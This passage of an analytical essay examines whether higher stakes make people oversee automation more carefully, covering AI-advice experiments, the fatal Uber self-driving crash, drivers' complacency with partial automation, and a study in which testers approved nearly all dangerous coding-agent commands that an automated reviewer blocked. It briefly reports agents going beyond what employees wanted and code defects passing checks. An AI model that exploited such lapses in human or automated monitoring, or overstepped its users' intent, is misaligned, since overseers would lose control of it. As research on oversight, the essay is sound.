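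The figures support a much weaker conclusion. Accuracy was 48% both on the high-stakes reviews and with fixed pay, no better than chance. If participants had followed good advice noticeably more often without following more bad advice, their accuracy should have risen. The reported improvement is tiny, 0.023 on a scale that runs to 1. The paper also describes it as a reduction in overreliance, although failing to take good advice is underreliance. The researchers rejected about 75% of submissions because workers failed attention checks, were distracted or used AI to answer questions about themselves. The people they analysed were therefore an unusually attentive minority.

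In a second experiment, 76 people saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI's prediction. The gain from high stakes was no longer statistically significant. Again, on the low-stakes reviews, participants who could lose money abandoned correct answers more often than those with fixed pay. Some of the highlights made little sense. For example, the word "is" counted as a sign that a review was genuine. In 2025, Haduong and Smith revised the paper, added experiments with time limits and took the word "improves" out of the title. They report in the revised version that pressure helped people use advice in some combinations with explanations and hindered them in others.

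The payment scheme may also have created less pressure than it seems. Three mistakes on the eight high-stakes reviews would wipe out the $2 bonus, and someone guessing at random would make at least three about six times in seven. Participants received no feedback, so they could not know when the bonus was gone, but anyone who felt they were guessing might have suspected it. People have little reason to try if they expect to lose the bonus whatever they do.

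### Real money at a bank

Crowd workers may also behave differently from people who make such decisions in their own bank. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 130 customers at two branches of a large German savings bank. Each customer decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten real personal loans, then received advice and decided again. The researchers supplied the money, and at least one customer in ten would receive the actual outcome of one randomly chosen decision.

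The experiment varied the source of the advice, not the stakes. Customers believed the advice came from an AI, from a banker who had worked with an AI, or from a banker alone. On the four loans where the advice was identical, customers followed it 79% of the time when they heard that a banker had worked with the AI, and 68% of the time when they heard that it came from the AI alone. The difference was larger for riskier loans. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to emotional trust in the banker, because customers followed the banker who had worked with an AI about as often as the banker alone, and a further online experiment found no sign that people expected better advice from a banker and an AI together.

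The bankers oversaw the AI and had the final say over its advice. Twenty-seven of them assessed loans before and after seeing the AI's estimate of the risk. Two of each banker's recommendations were then chosen at random, and the banker earned €10 for each one that proved correct. The bankers changed some of the AI's recommendations, but their final advice was no more accurate than the AI's alone. A customer who felt reassured by the banker's involvement was therefore relying on a check that had not improved accuracy. The same could happen elsewhere, for example when a manager signs off a report because an analyst has read the AI's draft.

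Every loan put the same €100 at risk and only the chance of losing it differed, so the customers' behaviour with riskier loans is not evidence about higher stakes. The €100 also overstates the real money involved. Under the terms customers were given, each decision had about a 1 in 200 chance of counting for real money, which makes a €100 investment worth about 50 cents on average.

### Why the results conflict

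The table compares the AI experiments. Each amount is what a participant could gain or lose on a single decision. It is an average where only some decisions counted or where the bonus covered the whole task.

| Experiment | People | Highest stake per decision | How often the AI was wrong | Could participants check the advice? | Effect of higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment | 450 | 20 cents, plus instant feedback | On some puzzles, by design | Yes, by working out the answer | Rejected 42% of wrong advice instead of 20% |
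| Marcoccia and colleagues, three paid experiments | 2,508 | 10 cents | Almost always | Only from memory or another source | With AI, 5 to 7 points more correct answers; few admitted ignorance |
| Haduong and Smith, first version | 161 | 80 cents | About half the time | Hardly | Slightly more good advice taken, in one of two experiments; no gain in accuracy |
| Johnson | 52 | About 11 pence, plus a story | 30% of the time | Partly, by looking for symptoms | More deliberation and more wrong advice followed; no gain in accuracy |
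| Yang and colleagues | 130 | About 50 cents | 3 recommendations in 10 | Only by weighing the loan details | Not tested |

One explanation, in line with the inspection rule, is that higher stakes help only when people can verify the answer. The puzzles fit this well, since anyone can test a proposed answer with simple arithmetic. So do the fake reviews, where people could barely do better than chance. In experiments where people worked through mazes with an AI's help, Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that both the effort of checking and a money reward affected overreliance, as the rule predicts. The Blockies fit less well, because participants with more at stake followed more wrong advice even though they had a list of symptoms to look for. The explanation could still hold if the symptoms were too hard to see, but researchers would then need to measure how well people can verify each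 answer before raising the stakes.

Feedback is at least as good an explanation as higher stakes, because the largest improvement came in the only experiment in which people learned after every answer whether they were right. Feedback also corrects people's confidence in wrong advice, which payment did not change in the film experiments. Someone who has just lost 20 cents by trusting the chatbot knows that it can sound confident and be wrong. Without feedback, higher stakes may only make people think longer about advice that still looks right to them. But the experiment changed both the stakes and the feedback, so we can't tell from it alone which one caused the improvement.

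The studies' results may conflict partly because the share of wrong advice differed. If higher stakes made people trust AI less in every study, that would look like an improvement in the film experiments, where nearly all the advice was wrong. It would bring no clear gain with the fake reviews, where half the advice was right, and could easily lower accuracy with the Blockies, where 70% was right. But a loss of trust cannot explain why Johnson's participants followed more wrong advice, which suggests that they trusted the AI more or themselves less.

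The effects of money and story are harder to separate, because only Johnson used a story, and he tripled the bonus at the same time. Holt and Laury's lotteries suggest that imagined consequences change little, and both of Johnson's groups thought the task important. The longer deliberation may therefore have come from the bonus or the stricter target. An experiment could separate these effects by changing only the story for one set of participants, then keeping the story the same for another set and changing the bonus and target.

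Chance may also explain some of the disagreement. Johnson compared two groups of fewer than 30 people each, and the groups in Haduong and Smith's experiments had between 34 and 45. Experiments this small can produce opposite results when the true effect is close to zero. The film experiments had about 200 people in each group, and their main results held across all three versions. The evidence that small payments reduce reliance on bad advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that higher stakes increase it, although the AI in the film experiments was hardly ever right.

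None of the AI experiments offered a bonus close to the one in Nairobi, which averaged $65 per correct answer and was worth far more in local buying power. Their highest stakes were about the price of a coffee, and only the participants themselves gained or lost by their decisions. Results at 10 or 20 cents cannot show how a doctor would treat AI advice when a patient might die.

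## Why do safety drivers stop watching when lives are at stake?

The AI experiments put only small sums at risk, and people might check properly if a mistake could kill someone. Safety drivers, who supervise self-driving cars on public roads, provide a test of this. If such high stakes were enough to keep people attentive, these drivers should hardly ever look away.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators had the car's data and video from a camera facing the driver.

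The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been on public roads for 39 minutes, and the software had been driving without interruption for the last 19. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. The table shows the final six seconds.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
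|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a curve onto a straight road | Still looking down |
| About 2 | Could still stop in time with full braking | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency but holds off braking for a second | Looks up at about this point |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
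| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond. The car depended on the driver because its software detected too late that Herzberg was crossing its path. This happened because the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time. Uber had also set Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving.

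Vasquez's streaming account was playing a television show throughout the drive, and the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. Her lawyers disputed this, but in their account she was also looking away from the road. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*, they said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee.

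The Uber safety driver was trained and experienced. She had taken a three-week Uber course of a kind in which trainees practised with motorised dummy pedestrians, and she told investigators that she routinely met jaywalkers at work. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's whole fleet had completed it about 50,000 times.

Uber had removed most of what might have reminded Vasquez to watch the road. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. That employee watched the road too, and would have noticed if the driver was using a phone. Uber then gave the note-taking to the driver, with a simpler tablet, so that it could put more cars on the road. The camera remained, but supervisors seldom reviewed the video, usually only after someone reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had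 ever checked Vasquez's recordings. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

Under its rules, Uber could dismiss drivers for using a phone at the wheel. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. A driver who picked up a phone would therefore probably escape notice, and might keep the job if caught.

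Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and accepted three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Her lawyer told the judge that such a crash was bound to happen eventually once Uber had left drivers alone in the cars.

A single crash cannot show how most safety drivers behave. Uber employed 254 of them in Tempe, and people examined this drive closely because someone died. The 18 drivers Uber caught are some evidence that Vasquez was not alone, and the true number was probably higher because there were so few checks. But other drivers may have kept watching the road because lives were at stake. The case proves only that overseers can stop paying attention even when they know the stakes are real.

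### How the danger comes to feel smaller

People who watch for a rare event tend to get worse at noticing it the longer they watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Supervising a car also seems to tire people more than driving one. In three simulator experiments by NASA's Fatigue Countermeasures Lab, participants spent 48 minutes driving a quiet country road and another 48 minutes supervising a car that drove itself. They showed more signs of nodding off while supervising than while driving, and afterward they felt sleepier and reacted more slowly. The effects were stronger in people who had slept less.

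That explains some lapses, but it fits Vasquez poorly. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and came only about 15 minutes into the drive, on the same stretch of road where she later hit Herzberg. She had put her phone in the console before leaving the garage. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and attributed her distraction to automation complacency, which is reduced monitoring of a system that has worked well so far. Complacency can build up over months, and a night's sleep does not undo it. According to research that the NTSB cites, people are worse at detecting a system's failures when it rarely fails, much as radiologists miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. A safety driver can therefore get worse at catching failures as the car becomes more reliable.

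This can happen to someone who reasons sensibly. Suppose a new driver guesses that the car will do something dangerous on 1 run in 10, and gives that guess only as much weight as ten earlier runs would deserve. After 73 safe runs, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to 1 in 83. By the inspection rule, the value of looking for a fault depends on the chance that there is one, so watching now seems worth about an eighth of what it did on the first day, even though the car and the harm it could do haven't changed.

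The driver is right to lower the estimate, but 73 runs are far too few to reveal a rare failure. A car that killed someone on 1 run in 1,000 would still complete 73 runs safely 93% of the time. Even the fleet's 50,000 runs were weak evidence of how the car would do unwatched, because safety drivers had been there to take over. Such a safety record can still persuade drivers that they don't need to watch.

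The watching was still worth paying for. If it prevents one death in 50,000 runs, and a life is worth $10 million, it is worth $200 a run, and a run took about 24 minutes on the night of the crash. But that value is an average over many runs, and the driver experiences them one at a time. On nearly every run, looking at a phone relieves the boredom and nothing bad happens, so the driver gets a small, certain reward for taking the risk.

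A company can do little about how rare fatal crashes are, but it can make a reprimand likely, and a likely reprimand may influence a driver's daily choices more than a very unlikely death. If Uber had reviewed the video from 1 in 20 runs, a driver who used a phone on every run would have had only about a 2% chance of going unnoticed for 73 runs.

### Drivers who risk their own lives

Vasquez was not hurt, and perhaps she would have watched more closely if the danger had been mainly to herself. Private drivers who use partial automation are in that position. Their cars steer and keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but the drivers must watch the road throughout and are among the first to be hurt in a crash.

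The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has worked with MIT to study drivers who use partial automation. In an early study, summarised in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, volunteers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist as at the start. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis with 29 more people in three groups. Overall, participants were more likely to be distracted or to drive hands-free with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, and in two groups this got worse in the second half of the month.

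From the beginning, the third group was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). The researchers recruited these drivers because they drove a lot on motorways, where the system works best. Reagan and colleagues suggest that this exposure may have made them trust the system sooner, as the arithmetic above would predict. But this group also had newer software, so the study cannot separate the two explanations.

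In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla for a month. The car's Autopilot sensed whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly. If not, it flashed a reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
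|---|---|---|
| First reminders only, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Drivers with a hand on the wheel when a reminder began | 80% | 43% |

The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car before it did something they disliked. They responded to reminders sooner, then went back to what they had been doing. Some nudged the wheel with a knee. The numbers are small, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts in the whole month, but the pattern is suggestive. A lockout is trivial compared with a crash, but it follows inattention predictably and within seconds, and people adapted to it within weeks. Over about 12,000 miles on Autopilot, the 14 drivers had little opportunity to learn from crashes.

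Pnina Gershon, one of the researchers, calls such responses "check behaviors," meaning brief glances or touches that satisfy the monitoring system without bringing the driver's attention back. She described them in the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026), after two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free system. One driver had been searching for navigation information on the car's screen, and the other had been using a phone while impaired.

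None of these studies had a low-stakes group, so they cannot show how much the danger affected drivers' attention. The same people might have looked away even more in a car that could not hurt them. But the studies do show that the risk to drivers' own safety is not enough to stop their attention from slipping over a month.

Professional experience may not be enough to keep safety drivers watching either. In *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (2025), Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues studied eight professional bus drivers who supervise small self-driving shuttles in Linköping, Sweden. The operators wore eye-tracking glasses during the first and last hours of a shift. They failed to look left in 21% of the situations that called for it, right in 38% and behind in 58%.

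Tiredness does not obviously explain the missed glances. Over two months in a second study, operators slept less than six hours before 27% of their shifts but reported being sleepy on only 1% of shifts. The researchers did not record the same people driving an ordinary bus on the route, so some of the missed glances may be normal for bus drivers. The shuttles also travel at about 13 km/h, and the operators may have judged, perhaps correctly, that little could go wrong at that speed.

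### Keeping a willing driver awake

Companies that test self-driving cars have put much of their effort into managing fatigue. In *Waymo's fatigue risk management framework*, Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues propose ways to prevent, monitor and mitigate fatigue among people who test Waymo's cars on the road. Ahlström and colleagues cite this framework and write that such programmes include continuing education, guidelines on awareness and reporting, real-time checks of vigilance, extra activities to keep the operator engaged, and schedules that adapt to the operator's condition.

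Most of these measures seem designed for drivers who want to watch but need help staying alert. Reporting guidelines work only if drivers admit that they are tired, which they are unlikely to do if it costs them a shift's pay, so Ahlström and colleagues say that the full set of measures depends on trust between operators and employers. This approach is reasonable for drowsiness, because a driver who cares deeply about pedestrians can still fall asleep, but less reasonable for a driver who is rested and bored. Real-time checks are the exception, because a camera can detect that a driver's eyes have left the road whatever the reason.

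After the crash, Uber made changes that dealt with both problems. It put two people back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Looking away now had a quick and likely consequence, which fear of a crash had not provided. The NTSB said only that adding the second person and the camera "begins to address" the failures of oversight. The Tesla study supports that caution, because drivers who know a chime sounds after several seconds may learn to look up just before it.

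### What a simulator leaves out

Researchers cannot stage a fatal collision with a pedestrian on a public road, so much of what they know about supervising automated cars comes from simulators, where a crash harms nobody. Simulator and road studies both found that people were less attentive when supervising than when driving. NASA's simulator participants were less alert, and Volvo's drivers on the road were more distracted. The sizes of these effects cannot be compared, because NASA measured sleepiness and reactions, while the road studies recorded what people did with their eyes and hands.

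Estimates of how long people need to take back control differ considerably. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from one set of 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers. A separate analysis of published experiments had found an average of 2.72 seconds. Liang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that times on real roads and in simulators can differ substantially.

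Danger may have made drivers of real cars take over faster, but other explanations are at least as good. If they were company test drivers, they probably had their hands near the wheel and expected trouble, whereas participants in experiments are often reading or talking on the phone. Urgency alone does not seem to explain the gap. In 28 examples that Liang and colleagues list from three studies, urgent takeovers still took 1.88 to 3.70 seconds on average. A fair comparison would need the same drivers to face the same failures, equally often, in a simulator and in a real car.

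Takeover times also leave out the most important part of a safety driver's job, which is noticing a problem without being alerted to it. Experimenters usually start timing at an alarm, but on the road there may be none. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) analysed 6,206 of the 16,446 recordings they had collected of real takeovers by 364 drivers using partial automation. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system had switched off in 65.6% of cases, so they had usually noticed something for themselves.

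Vasquez responded well enough to an alarm earlier in the drive. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car signaled that it was handing back control, and three seconds later she took over. But when Herzberg stepped into the road, the car sounded no alarm until a fifth of a second before impact, so Vasquez had to notice the danger unaided.

Wang and Zhou's recordings each cover only the 20 seconds around a takeover, so they leave out failures that the driver never noticed. They do show that taking over doesn't end the danger. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases where the car was closing on the vehicle ahead as the system switched off, it came closer to a collision in the next five seconds than in the previous five.

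Simulators are especially poor at producing complacency. In *When Context Dominates*, a simulator experiment by Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), each participant met two kinds of hazard, a pedestrian and a crashed vehicle, under three levels of distraction. The kind of hazard affected how they handled the car more than the distraction did. This is weak evidence that distraction matters little for safety drivers, because the distractions were a conversation and a memory task, which leave the eyes free. Participants also met several hazards in one session, so they had every reason to expect another, whereas Vasquez had 73 runs in which to stop expecting one.

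People lose alertness in harmless simulators and also become more distracted on real roads, so it is still unclear whether the absence of danger makes them monitor less. A harmless test could reproduce much of the problem if it lasted long enough and failures were rare enough. Even with nothing at stake, a half-hour session full of emergencies would probably make drivers look more reliable than they are.

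### When should the driver take over?

Even a safety driver who watches constantly has to decide when to take over. The employer wants the driver to act early to keep people safe, but its engineers also want to know what the software would have done, which a later takeover reveals. Instructions can make a driver take over earlier or later without changing how well the driver sees the road.

According to the NTSB, Uber expected its safety drivers to intervene only if a collision was imminent, not just because the software had made an error such as misclassifying an object. By this standard, a driver who saw the software mistake a pedestrian for a vehicle should have intervened only if the car was about to crash.

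In the earlier examples, a developer who thought for another minute before approving a command lost only that minute, but a driver who waits for better evidence loses room to stop. In Tempe, by the NTSB's figures, a driver could count on stopping in time by braking fully about two seconds before impact, but the software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before. A driver who waited until the danger was that clear would have had to brake instantly to have any hope of stopping.

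Uber had also made the software slow to act. After detecting an emergency, the software held off hard braking for a second so that false alarms would not cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. Uber relied on the driver to step in, but the software gave no alert when that second began. Either delay might have been defensible if the other safeguard had acted quickly, but together they left very little time.

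Instructions also affect the statistics. Suppose a car makes 100 doubtful manoeuvres in a week, two of which would end in a crash if nobody intervened. Drivers told to step in at the first doubt might intervene 60 times, while drivers told to wait until a collision is imminent might intervene 5 times. The car would look 12 times better on miles per intervention in the second case, though it is the same car and its passengers are in more danger.

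Inattention also lowers the number of interventions. Vasquez did not intervene between handing control to the car, 19 minutes before the crash, and grabbing the wheel. The count for that period would be the same if the car had needed no help. A low count can mean that the software is good, that the company told its drivers to wait before intervening, or that the driver wasn't watching.

Uber's tablet let drivers record whether they had taken over because of a hazard or only because the software had behaved oddly. This distinction makes a count of takeovers more informative, but the count still depends on drivers' judgment and on their noticing the problem. An analyst would also need to know what instructions the drivers were following and, ideally, have a simulation of what the car would have done without intervention.

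### Robotaxis and the crash record

As companies have moved from testing to carrying passengers, the human observer has had less control over the car. Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA 'Investigates' Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic Laws* (2025). On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in the same city. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified them. Cybercabs have no conventional steering wheel or pedals (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026), so an observer in one could not steer around a pedestrian, however carefully they watched.

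Waymo and Zoox still employ test drivers. In *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, Richman (2026) reports at least 24 injuries to these drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. One Waymo driver took 175 days off work after a car braked hard for children in its path. But danger gives people a reason to pay attention only if doing so helps them avoid it, and watching the road does little to protect these drivers from a car that brakes without warning.

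Commentators use the crash reports that NHTSA collects on automated vehicles to judge how safe the cars are. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), published in a newsletter critical of Tesla, argued in November that the latest reports show robotaxi crashes rising faster than the miles driven. It also counted five interventions by remote operators. If the analysis is right, it is a reason to worry about the cars, but it does not show whether the people supervising them were paying attention.

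Crash reports are a poor guide to supervisors' attention because they only cover crashes. There is no crash to report when a supervisor takes over in time, or when one spends an hour looking at a phone and the road stays clear. Even when there is a crash, the supervisor may be left out. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces the summary of a report from Dallas in September 2026. The car drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph with two riders on board, and one customer later reported seeking medical care. The summary does not mention a supervisor or where one was looking.

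Uber's crash record gave little warning before Herzberg's death. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while the software was driving. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and a passer-by vandalised it in two more. In one of the other two, the test car clipped a bent post in a cycle lane, and in the other, its driver swerved into a parked car to avoid oncoming traffic. The evidence that Uber's drivers were using their phones was in the videos from inside the cars, not in the crash record.

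## Do people supervise AI agents less carefully in a test environment?

A developer who approves a coding agent's actions seems better placed to supervise than a safety driver, because the agent stops before a risky step and shows the command, but the developer still has to read it. The main evidence on whether developers read these commands is a study Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made automatic checks the default in Claude Code.

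A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automated reviewer, an AI model that judges each action before the agent carries it out, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

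| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. They refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it let through, so the testers and the reviewer together would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the reviewer alone.

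With so many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. But the study compared the testers with software, not with people doing real work who had something to lose, so it cannot show by itself whether the test made people careless.

### The missing false alarms

Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so nobody can separate their sensitivity from their threshold. If they refused 0.5% of safe commands, their d' would be about 1.5, the same as the developer's in the worked example. With more at stake, they could have lowered their threshold and caught half of the dangerous commands while refusing 7% of the safe ones. But if they refused 3% of safe commands, their d' would be only about 0.8, and to catch half of the dangerous ones they would have to refuse 22% of the safe ones, which few developers would tolerate for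 long.

Without the refusal rate for safe commands, it is also hard to interpret the change over a session. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This may be a vigilance decrement, a decline in attention over time. But if their refusals of safe commands also fell from 3% to 0.5%, their ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones (d') would have stayed at about 0.9. They would only have become more willing to approve commands, which is partly reasonable after 50 harmless prompts.

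Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor placed the command at random. If the placement wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked without reading.

But a high threshold can't explain the whole gap between the testers and the software. In this setting, the software was also far better at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the automated reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. To match the d' implied by that figure and the 89%, the testers would have had to refuse fewer than one safe command in a million. The two figures come from different sets of actions and different versions of the reviewer, but no plausible correction for those differences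 would close so wide a gap.

### Would developers protect their own code better?

The testers were not working on their own projects, which could have lowered their refusal rate. They had little reason to read closely, and they lacked a developer's knowledge of a familiar system. Someone who recognises the name of the live database may stop at a command that looks routine to a stranger. The testers may also have judged, correctly, that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting, so a tester who approved the deletion of an unused database did not necessarily misread the command.

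Other features of the study could have made the testers more careful than developers usually are. They knew someone was watching, and every session included a clearly dangerous command. Developers would probably still refuse more than 13.6% of such commands if their own live systems were at risk, but the study cannot show whether they would refuse 20% or 80%.

People do stop some dangerous actions at work. Anthropic also tested its reviewer on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. Some of these cases were in the collection because the employee had refused the action. But the collection leaves out dangerous actions that nobody ever noticed, so it can't show what share of dangerous actions employees catch.

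Anthropic was also promoting a product. In the August announcement, it described the automated reviewer as a way to let agents work alone for longer and reported that business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes. It compared the reviewer with an average user clicking through prompts, though in the earlier post it had called the switch "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. This doesn't cast doubt on the count of 143, but it matters for the choice of setting, because a study of developers guarding their own live systems would have been harder to run and might have made the case for automation look weaker.

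### What people approve on real projects

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe. On its own, the figure is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect overseer would approve 99% of commands if 1 in 100 were faulty. The developer in the worked example, with a d' of 1.5, could approve 97% of all commands and catch about a third of the faulty ones, which is better than approving everything but still poor protection.

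The same product sometimes shows users a plan before the agent starts work, and they reject 39% of these plans, so people are willing to say no to the agent. But a user may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, without suspecting any danger. Plans are also rarer than permission prompts, and they appear before work begins, when changes are easy to make. The contrast with permission prompts suggests that the form and frequency of a request affect how people answer it, even when the project and its stakes are the same.

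Many users have stopped reading some permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. These users were working on their own projects, where mistakes have real consequences, although a sensible developer might also switch off the checks in a sandbox or on a weekend project.

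The consequences of an agent's actions in real use can be minor. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used an AI model to classify nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. The researchers could not tell whether some actions were simulated, and they believed that many apparent data thefts were really tests. Records of "real use" may therefore mix the real and test settings that a comparison would need to separate.

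### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. An AI model graded sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. It used the harm scale described earlier and also judged how explicitly the user had asked for each action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity that the company tested.

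These percentages could differ even if the two methods let through the same amount of harm. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and 63 of each contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, including those 63, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 automated sessions, including the 63 harmful ones, the share would be 2.4%. They might flag more automated sessions because blocked attempts also look suspicious. Anthropic does not report how many sessions of each kind there were or how many its systems flagged.

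The automated reviewer was still optional in those months, so users also chose their method. Those who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves would have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise the figure for manual approval no matter how well they reviewed.

Even in a session with manual approval, a rule written weeks earlier could have let the harmful action through without a person seeing it. The grading may also have favoured the automated reviewer, because some of its misses would not have been counted if the AI model that graded the sessions overlooked the same kinds of harm as the AI model that reviewed the actions. The comparison agrees with the tester study about which method is safer for a typical user, but it does not measure how often people approve harmful commands they have seen.

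### Experienced users

People hand over more decisions as they get used to the agent. In the February study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let every action run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, users did so more than 40% of the time. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

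Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and it may be a better use of attention than reading hundreds of prompts. But someone who approves each step can refuse one instead of interrupting, so part of the increase in interruptions may come from the switch to automatic approval rather than from closer watching. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it.

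In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about what they needed. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but these users seem to have been checking mostly whether the work was going well, and a person can do that attentively and still miss a command that deletes the wrong files.

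### Checking without finding the fault

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people, who said they checked more when the stakes were higher. The researchers then ran an experiment to see how well people's checking works.

Thirty-six programmers each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two more, its code visibly failed an automatic check. In the last two, its code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

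Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result. The rate varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix a defect, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of these 71 failures, participants did more than run the compulsory check, but their extra checks were often unsuited to the defect. In 23 cases, they made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five more, they tested for a problem the code didn't have. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

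These programmers might have spent longer if the stakes had been higher, but they would not necessarily have tested an approved charge against an equal refund. Skill seems to have mattered too. Those who rated themselves advanced fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though one group had only seven people and the other six. Misplaced confidence is another obstacle, as it was in the film experiments.

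One participant blamed the setting, saying that "these tasks felt low stakes" and so deserved less effort. Dissanayake and colleagues did not vary the stakes, so their experiment cannot show whether this person would have found more defects at work. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the defect, but they may have spent some of the extra time on the repair.

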